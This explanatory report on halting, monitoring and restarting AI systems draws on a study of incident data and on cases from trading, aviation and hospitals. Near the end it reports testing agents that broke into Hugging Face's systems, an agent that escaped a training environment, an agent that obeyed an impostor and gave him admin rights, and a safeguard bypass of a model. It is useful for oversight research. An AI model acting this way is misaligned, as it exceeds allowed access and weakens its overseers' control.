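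The content of the seven supports his criticism better than their number does. California requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer modifies the licensed system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. The Chinese measures mainly concern illegal content and consumer services. Only three of the seven provide for stopping a system in operation, and the EU's gives that power to private parties.

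South Korea and Vietnam give public officials the power to have a system stopped. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and whoever receives the request must comply unless they have good cause not to. In Vietnam, the competent agencies can require a temporary suspension after a serious incident. A tenant who loses her rent money probably couldn't rely on the South Korean rule, because the harm to her is financial.

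### What happened in 1,213 incidents

Perez also examined how often anyone stops a harmful AI system in practice. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two language models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately read the reports on 1,400 incidents. They recorded what had stopped each system and, if nothing had, whether anything could have. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213:

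| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The company withdrew or paused the system | 76 |
| A government or agency ordered a stop | 58 |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A built-in technical stop worked | 32 |
| No stop, although one was available | 340 |
| No stop, because nobody had the legal authority to require one | 506 |
| No stop, because the technology didn't exist | 126 |

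The study recorded no stop in 972 incidents, or 80%, partly because of how Perez defined a stop. In 2016 a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and continued its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but this didn't count as a stop because the harm was already over. The database also collects things that went wrong, so a system that someone halted in time is less likely to appear in it. The 80% therefore doesn't mean that people fail to stop four in five harmful systems.

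Of the 241 stops, 32 came from technology built into the system and the other 209 came from people and institutions. The study counts Robodebt as one of the court-ordered stops, although Perez acknowledges that the government had already ended the practice.

The most striking result concerns the 632 incidents in which a stop was possible but absent. In 506 of them, or 80%, the study found that legal authority was missing. The share varies greatly with the type of harm and with how independently the system acted:

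| Incidents | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Harm from information | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| System only produced outputs | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System assisted a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| System acted over several steps with little supervision | 5 | 30 | 14% |

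The constructed city's model produces a score and causes economic harm, so it resembles the incidents in which the technology wasn't the problem. The city can switch the model off at any time, but there may be no one outside the benefits department who can force it to, which was also the problem with Robodebt.

However, the 80% depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez instructed the models to treat harm from AI-generated content on online platforms, such as deepfakes, as a gap in the law. He reasoned that victims mainly lacked a legal right to have the material removed, including across borders. But he also recorded that platforms can't reliably screen out such content in advance, so one could equally call this a technical gap.

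Claude cited the rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Excluding those 331 leaves 175 cases in which authority was missing and 126 in which technology was missing, which lowers the legal share from 80% to 58%. Counting them all as technical gaps instead would lower it to 28%. In his own check, Perez reversed only the 78 cases in which the rule had settled a disagreement between the models, which lowered the share to between 68% and 77%.

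The two models also often disagreed about whether a stop was feasible. They gave the same answer to that question in only 60% of incidents, compared with 80% on what had stopped the system and 91% on whether AI was central to the harm. The 60% agreement corresponds to a weak 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Perez settled the disagreements with rules he had mostly fixed in advance and with his own judgement. He also rechecked 24 difficult cases in which the models agreed, and changed five.

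Many disagreements concerned companies that could have switched off their own system but had no duty to. One reader might classify such a case as a stop that was available but unused, and another as a case where nobody had the authority to require a stop. These two categories together make up 846 of the 972 incidents without a stop. The conclusion that someone usually had the means to stop the system is therefore safer than the exact split between the categories.

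### What stock traders must be able to do

Financial regulators are stricter about stopping software, partly because of a failure at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, its order system went out of control for 45 minutes and cost the company more than $460 million.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how the failure happened. A technician installed new code on seven of Knight's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still contained an old function. A reused setting switched that function back on. It was supposed to stop buying or selling once it had filled a customer's order, but an earlier change had disconnected it from the count of completed trades, so it kept sending orders. Knight received 212 customer orders and carried out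 four million trades.

Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the error, but they weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw an enormous position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order, and the monitoring screen didn't display it.

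Knight also had no procedure for stopping the system when it behaved strangely. Its engineers looked for the fault while the software continued to trade. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which caused those to fail in the same way. Knight would have lost far less if someone had disconnected the system before investigating.

Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has set technical rules for algorithmic trading in the EU since January 2018. It requires a trading firm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. The firm's compliance staff must at all times have access to this function or be in direct contact with someone who does, though the regulation doesn't reserve it for any one office. Compliance staff don't earn their living from the trades, so they have less reason to hesitate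 before cancelling orders.

Cancelling orders would not have saved Knight, because most of the damage came from trades already completed and from the new orders that kept following. The EU regulation also addresses this by requiring firms to limit how many times a trading strategy can repeat. At that limit, the system must shut down automatically until a designated member of staff switches it back on.

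The hypothetical city could copy both rules by giving an official outside the benefits department access to the switch and having the payment software refuse further suspensions after a set number in one night. But Knight was losing its own money and was desperate to stop, while a city that wrongly suspends benefits saves money until someone objects. The city therefore needs more outside pressure than a trading firm does.

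### Stopping too readily

Stopping something can also be a mistake. In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing a huge oil spill. The US Department of the Interior then banned deepwater drilling for six months. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied ships to the rigs, challenged the ban in court.

Perez recounts how a federal court in Louisiana suspended the ban on deepwater drilling in June. The judge called it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" and objected that the department had assumed every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the ban and issued another with much the same effect, so drilling still stopped even though Hornbeck had won the argument about evidence. The judge held the department in contempt and awarded more than $500,000 in fees. An appeals court reversed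 the contempt ruling in 2013 because the judge's order had prohibited only the first ban.

The economic harm from the drilling ban is uncertain. A law journal article that Perez cites puts the loss at about 60,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast and reports a fall of about 71% in deepwater permits. A US government report in September 2010 estimated a temporary loss of 8,000 to 12,000 jobs. The spill and the stricter safety rules that followed would have reduced drilling even without a ban, so the ban's effect is hard to isolate. Still, some rigs left the Gulf, and they could not all return as soon as the ban ended.

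The judge's objection is weaker against software, because copies of the same program share their faults. Deepwater rigs have different equipment, crews and owners, so a failure on one is only weak evidence about the others. In March 2019 regulators worldwide grounded every Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, before investigators had established the cause. This was also a blanket stop on preliminary evidence, but all the aircraft had the same flight-control software. The constructed city's 400 daily suspensions come from a single model, so a fault in how it handles back pay affects everyone with back pay.

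On a normal day, the city can prevent most wrong suspensions without stopping the whole system. A full stop would spare 40 people a wrong suspension but let 360 others keep money they aren't entitled to. Stopping only the suspensions that follow unusual months would spare 35 people and let 35 others keep money they aren't entitled to. If a faulty data feed doubled everyone's recorded income overnight, these numbers would no longer apply and the city should stop everything.

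The consequences of stopping a system also depend on what it does. If the city halts software that takes benefits away, people keep their money. If it used the same software to approve new applications, a full stop would leave applicants waiting without support, and the city would need caseworkers ready to take over.

Perez suggests that public emergency orders to halt AI systems should give reasons, name the activity they cover and expire after a short period unless someone shows that they are still necessary. A city could apply the same limits to orders from its own officials, who would probably be more willing to act on incomplete evidence if a mistake cost little. In the hypothetical city, a needless one-day stop would mean paying €30 in benefits to each of the 360 tenants who weren't entitled to them. That would cost at most €10,800, and the city could recover part of it later.

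## Noticing that conditions have changed, and deciding on a restart

The hypothetical city approved its suspension system after testing it on past tenants and accepting that 10% of suspensions would be wrong. That figure depended on the model and on the tenants, data feeds and benefit rules at the time. Those conditions can change without the city's permission, so the error rate can change even if nobody edits the model.

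### How a system gets worse without anyone altering it

Engineers speak of drift, or dataset shift, when the cases a system handles come to differ from the ones its builder fitted it to, so that its outputs become less reliable. In the city this could happen in several ways:

- **The population shifts.** A large employer closes and hundreds of tenants receive redundancy pay in the same month. The model handles lump sums badly, so a rare mistake becomes a common one.
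- **A data feed breaks.** The tax authority starts sending income for the year to date instead of for the month. In June, a tenant who earns €1,100 a month appears to earn €6,600.
- **The law changes.** The legislature raises the income limit from €2,100 to €2,400 a month, but the model still scores people by cases that officials decided under the old limit.
- **People adapt.** Tenants who hide earnings learn to ask for cash. The model flags fewer of them, so a larger share of the people it does flag are entitled to their benefit.

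A broken feed can ruin the results overnight, which makes it easy to notice, but adaptation may take years and look like ordinary variation in any one month. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* shows how slow drift can add up for a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive care. The researchers fitted the model to patients from 2008–2010 and applied it unchanged to patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 admissions, it missed one more of the 11 patients who had sepsis and wrongly flagged seven more of the 89 who didn't.

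A change to the model itself is easier to deal with than drift. The provider knows the date and version number, can test the new version before releasing it, and can go back to the old one if the new one fails. Going back doesn't help with drift, because the old model is the one that is failing.

When one company updates its system, another company's system can also drift. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a hypothetical hospital that chains together systems from different suppliers. The first rates each patient's risk before surgery, and a later one uses that rating to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. The first supplier recalibrates its model, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives ratings unlike those its supplier tested it with, and may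 get worse even though nobody has changed it.

### How a hospital switched off its sepsis alert

In spring 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital was using the Epic Sepsis Model, from the health-records company Epic Systems. The model scores patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. In April, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital paused the alerts because nurses reported there were too many.

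To find out whether the nurses were right, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts the model would generate at a fixed threshold, with at most one per patient per day. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* covered hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's.

| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
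|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Alerts rose by 43% between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, while the number of patients fell by 35%, so the nurses were right about the volume. The table also shows that a hospital tracking only the total number of alerts would have noticed the change about a week later than one tracking the share of patients with an alert. One week after the first case, the total was still slightly below its earlier level, and after two weeks it was only 6% above the highest week before the pandemic. By then, the share had risen from 9% to 15%.

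Wong and colleagues didn't measure the model's accuracy over time, so the figures can't show whether it had declined. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more of them may have deserved an alert. But even correct alerts can be a burden when staff are short, and the hospitals' response was designed for bacterial sepsis and may not suit COVID-19. The hospital therefore had a reason to pause before anyone could establish the cause.

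Pausing the sepsis model probably also did less harm than it seemed to. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a check of the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model scored the first higher 63% of the time, compared with the 76–83% Epic had reported. Only 12% of patients with an alert went on to have sepsis. A monitor that compared April 2020 with the previous year would have used this poor performance as its baseline.

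The hospital made the decision using evidence from nurses, but Wong and colleagues don't name the official or committee responsible. A related letter on dataset shift recommends a standing committee of people who know the system and its clinical use, which would work through a monitoring checklist with the developer. *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, gives the details. Such a committee would settle in advance who hears the nurses' reports, and it would also need to be able to act between meetings.

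### Who sees the change first

The constructed city could use several kinds of trigger, and in most of them the first person to see the problem has no authority over the software:

| Trigger | Example | Who sees it first | May that person act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical threshold | Six of 20 sampled suspensions are wrong | The reviewer who checks the sample | Only if the city lets her, or a duty officer she can reach, hold the next batch |
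| Complaint count | Objections quadruple within a week | Staff who open the post | No, but they can alert the head of benefits |
| Outside event | A new income limit, or a new format for tax records | The city's lawyers, or the tax authority | No |
| Expiry date | Approval lapses after 12 months | Nobody needs to notice anything | Nobody needs to, if the payment software then refuses new suspensions |

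A statistical threshold has to balance false alarms against missed problems. Suppose reviewers check 20 random suspensions every day, which takes ten hours at half an hour each, and the city stops the system if six or more are wrong. At the usual error rate of 10%, chance alone would cause a stop on about 1% of days, or three times a year. By the earlier estimate, three needless one-day stops would cost at most €32,400. If the error rate jumped to 50%, the city would have a 98% chance of detecting the problem on the first day. If it rose to 20%, the chance would be only one in five each day, and detection would take about five days on average.

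Complaints cost nothing extra to collect and can reveal problems that nobody thought to sample for, but they arrive late, and some people never complain. If the error rate reached 50%, objections would rise from 25 a day to about 100, but only after the letters had arrived and tenants had replied. Reversals come even later because the reviewer has ten working days. The city's framework lists "more reversals than a preset limit" as a trigger for a stop. This trigger would work better if the city counted objections on the day they arrived.

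The city can learn of an outside change before any decision goes wrong. Its lawyers know about a new income limit months before it takes effect, and the tax authority knows when it will change its file format. But both may be unaware that the suspension system depends on the limit and the format. The city needs a list of the laws and data feeds it relied on when it approved the system, with someone responsible for watching each one.

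Expiry is the crudest trigger. If a system degrades at a random point in the year, an annual expiry date comes six months later on average. But expiry works even if the monitoring has failed or the head of benefits doesn't want to hear about problems, because someone has to make a case for continuing to use the system.

### What slow authority costs

Suppose the error rate rises from 10% to 50% while the number of suspensions stays at 400 a day. The system now makes 200 wrong suspensions a day instead of 40, so each day of delay adds 160. If a committee meets every 20 working days and the change is equally likely to happen on any of them, the next meeting will be ten working days away on average. By the time the committee acts, the city will have wrongly suspended an average of 1,600 more people, or up to 3,200 if the change comes just after a meeting.

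| Who has to decide | Average wait in working days | Additional wrong suspensions |
|---|---|---|
| An official who must answer within a day | 1 | 160 |
| A weekly meeting | 2.5 | 400 |
| A committee that meets every 20 working days | 10 | 1,600 |

These figures cover only the wait for a decision. If the city relies on objections and needs five working days to see the pattern, the delay adds 800 wrong suspensions to every row. If only the provider can switch the model off and it takes three days to respond, that adds 480. Faster monitoring achieves little by itself when only a committee can stop the model. Cutting detection time from five days to one would spare 640 people, while letting one official act between the monthly meetings would spare 1,440.

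### Approvals that depend on conditions

The EU AI Act requires a provider to monitor a high-risk system after selling it. Under *Chapter IX*, the provider must collect and review experience with the system to see whether it needs immediate correction, following a plan in the technical documentation. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for these plans, only three months before the duties begin for stand-alone systems.

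The Act also requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A customer that makes such a change to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

It can be hard to say which changes count as a substantial modification. CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, it has probably made a substantial modification. If it only retrains the model on the latest year of applications, or lowers the score needed for the shortlist, the answer is less clear. It would also be unclear for the constructed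 city if it lowered its threshold from 0.80 to 0.70, even though that would suspend many more people.

Drift alone doesn't count as a substantial modification, because nobody has modified the system. If the tax authority changes its data feed and half the suspensions are then wrong, the city's system keeps its approval. Only the monitoring, or the duty to suspend use of a risky system, can catch the problem.

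Since December 2022, American law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve changes to a medical device in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. According to the FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but any other significant change still needs one.

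Such a plan suits a sepsis model that needs regular retraining, because requiring months of review for every update would encourage the manufacturer to leave an ageing model in place. It is less useful for unexpected events such as a pandemic, which no manufacturer would have listed. The EU Act also exempts changes that the provider planned for in the original assessment, so a provider that foresees more changes on paper has to bring fewer back for review. CERRE points out that this gives providers a strategic choice about how broadly to define that assessment.

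### The American order to stop by default

The US government went further for its own agencies in April 2025, when the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Memorandum M-25-21 on "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies had a year to document safeguards, including tests before use, an impact assessment with an independent review, human oversight, and a chance to appeal where appropriate. If a system lacks these safeguards, the agency must "safely discontinue" it, even if nobody has proved that it is doing harm.

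M-25-21 also addresses drift more directly than the EU's rule on modifications. It requires agencies to design their monitoring to detect changes in the data or the context of use, and it counts a change of conditions or context as a "significant modification" if the change makes earlier evaluations misleading.

An agency can keep a system running without the safeguards in two main ways. A pilot is exempt if it is small and temporary and the agency's chief AI officer has certified it. The officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and reassess it if conditions change significantly. The agency must normally publish a summary.

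Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses in agencies' 2025 inventories and found that more than 85% of those in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. The safeguards may still exist, but nobody outside an agency can check those it hasn't described.

The AI risk management deadline for federal agencies passed on 3 April 2026. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed systems and moved four others back to development or retired them. The Department of Energy relabelled two AI assistants as not high-impact, which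 removed the need for safeguards. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, neither answered nor published an update.

Homeland Security published its inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had moved a licence-plate tool, in use since September 2025, back to pilot status and deleted the tool's safeguard entries. The border agency downgraded an identity-checking tool without giving a reason. ICE also retired a model that had scored people since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond, though the inventory doesn't show that the deadline was the cause.

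Agencies hardly used waivers. FedScoop found one at the Energy Department, which had waived the independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had rated the tool as not high-impact, so it presumably didn't need the waiver. Relabelling a tool as not high-impact is easier than waiving a requirement because, although the agency must document and publish its reasoning, it doesn't have to recertify the decision every year. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies listed 110 uses that the rules presume to be high-impact but the agencies had decided were not. Many argued that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's version of the policy, would instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making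 process, which is much easier to determine.

### When the organisation judges its own trigger

These agencies decide for themselves whether the rule that could stop their systems applies to them. The EU AI Act similarly relies on providers and deployers to judge whether their own systems have become risky. This makes sense because the organisation sees the data first and can act within hours. But it also bears the consequences if it decides that the rule applies or that its system has become risky.

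Managers at the Small Business Administration said that a model they were testing to detect fraud in pandemic loans wasn't high-impact, even though it could flag people's loans as fraudulent. M-25-21 presumes that fraud detection in government services is high-impact. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency's inspector general disagreed with the managers and noted that the project wasn't in the agency's inventory. The agency accepted the recommendation to improve how it identifies high-impact uses. An inspector general can make the agency defend its answer in public, but can't switch the model off.

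By contrast, Homeland Security's AI directive, in effect since September 2026, lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its prohibitions on certain uses. A critic quoted in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) objects that these waivers need no independent review or public notice and have no expiry date. The directive does require waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so waivers of the safeguards for high-impact AI arguably still need the yearly recertification in M-25-21. Waivers of prohibitions that exist only in the department's directive wouldn't need it.

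In the hypothetical city, the head of benefits could still be the first to judge whether the error rate has risen. Each time she decided not to stop the system, she would have to record her decision and the figures she relied on, and send the record to the chief auditor the same day. The auditor could then overrule her without having to discover the problem independently.

### From grounding to return: the Boeing 737 MAX

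Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and policies and found that none fully sets out when a stopped system may resume, although Anthropic's Fable 5 model returned in stages in 2026. Aviation has much more experience deciding when to restart.

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused the flight-control software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration estimated in an internal analysis that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

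On 10 March 2019 a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed, this time in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, and the EU's regulator did so the day after that. The FAA at first said it had no basis for a grounding, then ordered one on 13 March, citing new evidence of similarities between the crashes. The other regulators didn't have to wait for the FAA because each had authority over its own airspace.

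The return took 20 months. Boeing rewrote the software so that it compared two sensors instead of relying on one and could no longer push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA tested the changes, published its proposed conditions and took public comments. It lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, but before an aircraft could carry passengers, the airline had to install the software, reroute some wiring, test the sensors and make a test flight, and pilots had to complete new training. For newly built aircraft, the FAA issued the safety certificates itself instead of delegating the work to Boeing.

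American Airlines resumed passenger flights in late December. The EU's regulator made its own assessment and allowed the aircraft back in January 2021 with additional conditions. In China, commercial flights resumed only in January 2023. As with the grounding, no regulator had to accept another's judgement.

After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, the FAA grounded the 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel. It let each return to service after an inspection, and the first did so within three weeks. This grounding was narrower and shorter because the agency knew which part had failed and could check it on every aircraft.

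### What a restart rule has to state

The city's framework says that the chief auditor approves a restart "after a test on past cases". After drift, that test could be worthless, because the model may still perform well on the tenants of two years ago. The 737 MAX sequence suggests a fuller rule. In the constructed city, after a faulty feed had doubled everyone's recorded income, it might look like this:

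| What the rule must state | The city's answer |
|---|---|
| Who approves | The chief auditor, who doesn't answer to the head of benefits |
| What the city must know about the cause | Engineers have found and corrected the fault in the feed; if they can't explain it, suspensions that depend on the feed stay off |
| Which test the system must pass | At most 14 errors in 100 current cases that the model flags without suspending anyone |
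| How much restarts at once | 100 suspensions a day for the first week, then 400 |
| What stops it again | Six errors in the daily sample of 20 |
| When the approval ends | After six months, or earlier if the law or a data feed changes |
| What happens to past decisions | The city restores wrongly stopped payments before the restart, without waiting for objections |

With 100 cases, a system that is back at its usual 10% error rate has a 93% chance of passing the test, and one that is still at 20% has an 8% chance. A larger test would distinguish the two more reliably but take longer, and the city would keep paying people who aren't entitled in the meantime. The auditor could also ask whether 10% was ever acceptable. Boeing had to meet a higher standard than its aircraft had met before the crashes, and the Michigan sepsis model would have been poor even if its alerts had returned to their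 old level.

The FAA's conditions covered future flights. Compensation for the victims' families and the airlines came separately, partly through a settlement between Boeing and the US Department of Justice in January 2021. A benefits office can undo much more of the harm from a faulty system, so the restart rule should include redress.

If the city took ten working days to stop the system, the system would suspend 4,000 people in that time, 2,000 of them wrongly. Seven reviewers who spent half an hour on each file would need about 41 working days to check them. The city should first rerun the 4,000 cases with the correct incomes, which takes one night, and immediately repay everyone whose score falls below the threshold. That would reach the 1,600 people wrongly suspended because of the feed. The other 2,400 would include 400 people wrongly suspended through the system's usual errors, so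 the city should send all 2,400 the income figures it used and offer each of them a review.

If the city waited for people to object, it would miss many of them, as happened in Michigan. The city should also write to everyone it repays, because a tenant who borrowed money or incurred late fees may have a claim for more than the missing benefit. Those claims could take months to settle, but the system needn't stay off until then if the rule sets a deadline and names the official who must meet it.

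## Stopping AI agents and models whose control is split among companies

An AI agent is a system that can plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. Perez distinguishes agents from ordinary chatbots by their direct access to tools such as web browsers, files and outside services. For example, an agent can send a customer a refund instead of only explaining how to get one.

In a second constructed example, an online shop uses an agent to handle returns. An AI company runs the agent's model on its own servers. The model reads each complaint and writes out what should happen next, such as "refund €90 for order 512". This text has no effect until an ordinary program, which the shop runs on servers rented from a cloud company, reads it and instructs a payment service to send the money. The program can do this because it has the password to the shop's payment account.

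One afternoon the agent starts refunding whole orders when customers have returned only one item. It issues ten refunds a minute, each €60 too high. After 30 minutes, the shop's manager gets the AI company to block the model. The agent makes no new decisions, but its program still sends the 20 refunds in its queue. Another 300 have already reached customers' bank accounts. To get its €19,200 back, the shop has to ask 320 people for money they may have spent.

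The constructed city also had to correct past decisions after a stop, but its system ran once a night, so officials had a day to prevent the next batch. The shop's agent runs continuously, and its mistakes quickly spread to systems that other companies control.

### Six places to interrupt an agent

Perez lists six sites where someone could halt an agent. The table applies them to the shop:

| Site | What a halt achieves | What it leaves running or undone | Who usually controls it |
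|---|---|---|---|
| The model | It writes no new instructions | The program carries out earlier instructions | AI company |
| Interfaces to tools | The program can't reach the payment service | It may retry, or send gift vouchers instead | Shop |
| The program's server | The program stops | Someone can start it again on another server | Shop or cloud company |
| The model's servers | The model answers no requests | The program runs on, with refunds already ordered | AI company |
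| The processors | The model has nothing to run on | Today's export controls limit who can buy chips, not what runs on them | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | The equipment shuts down | Refunds stay sent, and the logs may be damaged | Utility or data centre |

Stopping an agent at any of these sites does not reverse a payment it has made or recall an email it has sent. Perez found no law in force that covers the servers a deployed agent runs on, the processors or the power supply, and none that provides for stopping an agent at several sites at once. Some researchers have proposed processors that work only while a manufacturer or regulator keeps renewing their authorisation.

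The shop should probably first cancel the program's payment password, which stops payments without anyone else's help. It can then empty the queue, shut down the program and ask the AI company to block the model. Cutting the power first could destroy the records that show which customers received too much.

The shop can also reduce its losses from a late stop by holding each refund for an hour before sending the money. If it noticed the fault after 30 minutes, it could cancel every wrong refund. If it took two and a half hours, 900 of the 1,500 refunds would have been sent, but it could cancel the other 600. Perez proposes that the law require such a delay only for irreversible actions that could do enough harm to justify it. An hour's delay could hurt someone who needs an emergency payment, though it would hardly hurt anyone waiting for a refund.

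Whoever receives a stop order must also be able to check that it is genuine. In one documented case that Perez describes, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. The shop therefore needs to verify stop orders with software that the agent doesn't control.

Companies that share control of an agent have little legal duty to help each other stop it. Under the EU AI Act, a customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties, and the original provider must give it information and technical access. But Perez points out that the Act ties this help to proving conformity, not to stopping the system. The duty to act can therefore pass to the company less able to act.

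Voluntary cooperation sometimes fills the gap. After the Conficker computer worm began spreading in November 2008, antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage domain names worked together to contain it. But according to one participant, the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Before anyone deploys an agent, Perez would instead require a plan for stopping it that binds every company whose help would be needed.

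### How an export control switched off Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals from both versions. The order applied to people inside and outside the country, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Perez reports that the Commerce Department issued it as an export-control directive, which the government hasn't published.

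American users also lost access, although the order didn't mention them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore had to suspend both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and told AI developers to consider whether they need ways to establish who their users are.

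The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It also argued that the vulnerabilities were minor, that other public models could find them and that nobody had shown any harm.

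Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, and the government has published no findings to compare it with. Outsiders can't tell whether the government overreacted or knew something it didn't disclose.

On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

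Anthropic could contest the order by arguing with officials and appealing to the public. Going to court would have been harder, because the 2018 law behind most American export controls exempts them from the usual judicial review of agency decisions. Constitutional claims remain possible. Anthropic's customers had even less say. If the constructed shop's agent had used Fable 5, it would have stopped working that Friday evening. The shop could have switched to an Anthropic model that the order didn't affect, but only if it had already tested its agent with that model.

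Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". That demand would have been reasonable even if the danger was real. The government had the authority to act, but nobody outside government could check whether it had enough evidence to justify it.

### An intrusion nobody could trace for four days

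In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

Hugging Face had the evidence and could defend its own systems, but it couldn't switch off the agents. OpenAI could, but it didn't yet know that the agents were responsible. If the agents had also attacked a second company, Hugging Face's defences wouldn't have protected that company. A regulator with the power to halt any agent in the country would have had the same problem as OpenAI for four days, because it wouldn't have known which company to call.

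### What companies now promise

Perez compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found that none provided for halting a model that was already running. They mostly committed the companies to delaying the development or release of a dangerous model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, a model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability needs safeguards even while it is still in development. A group of senior staff recommends those safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendation.

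OpenAI acted on this commitment in August 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company paused parts of its work because Astra, an unreleased model, presented a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had never paused development over safety concerns. Perez quotes the company as saying only that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level, and notes that development continued under stricter controls.

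A month later, an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training environment and ran for two and a half hours before the company stopped it, as Stan reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, apparently in response to the same incident.

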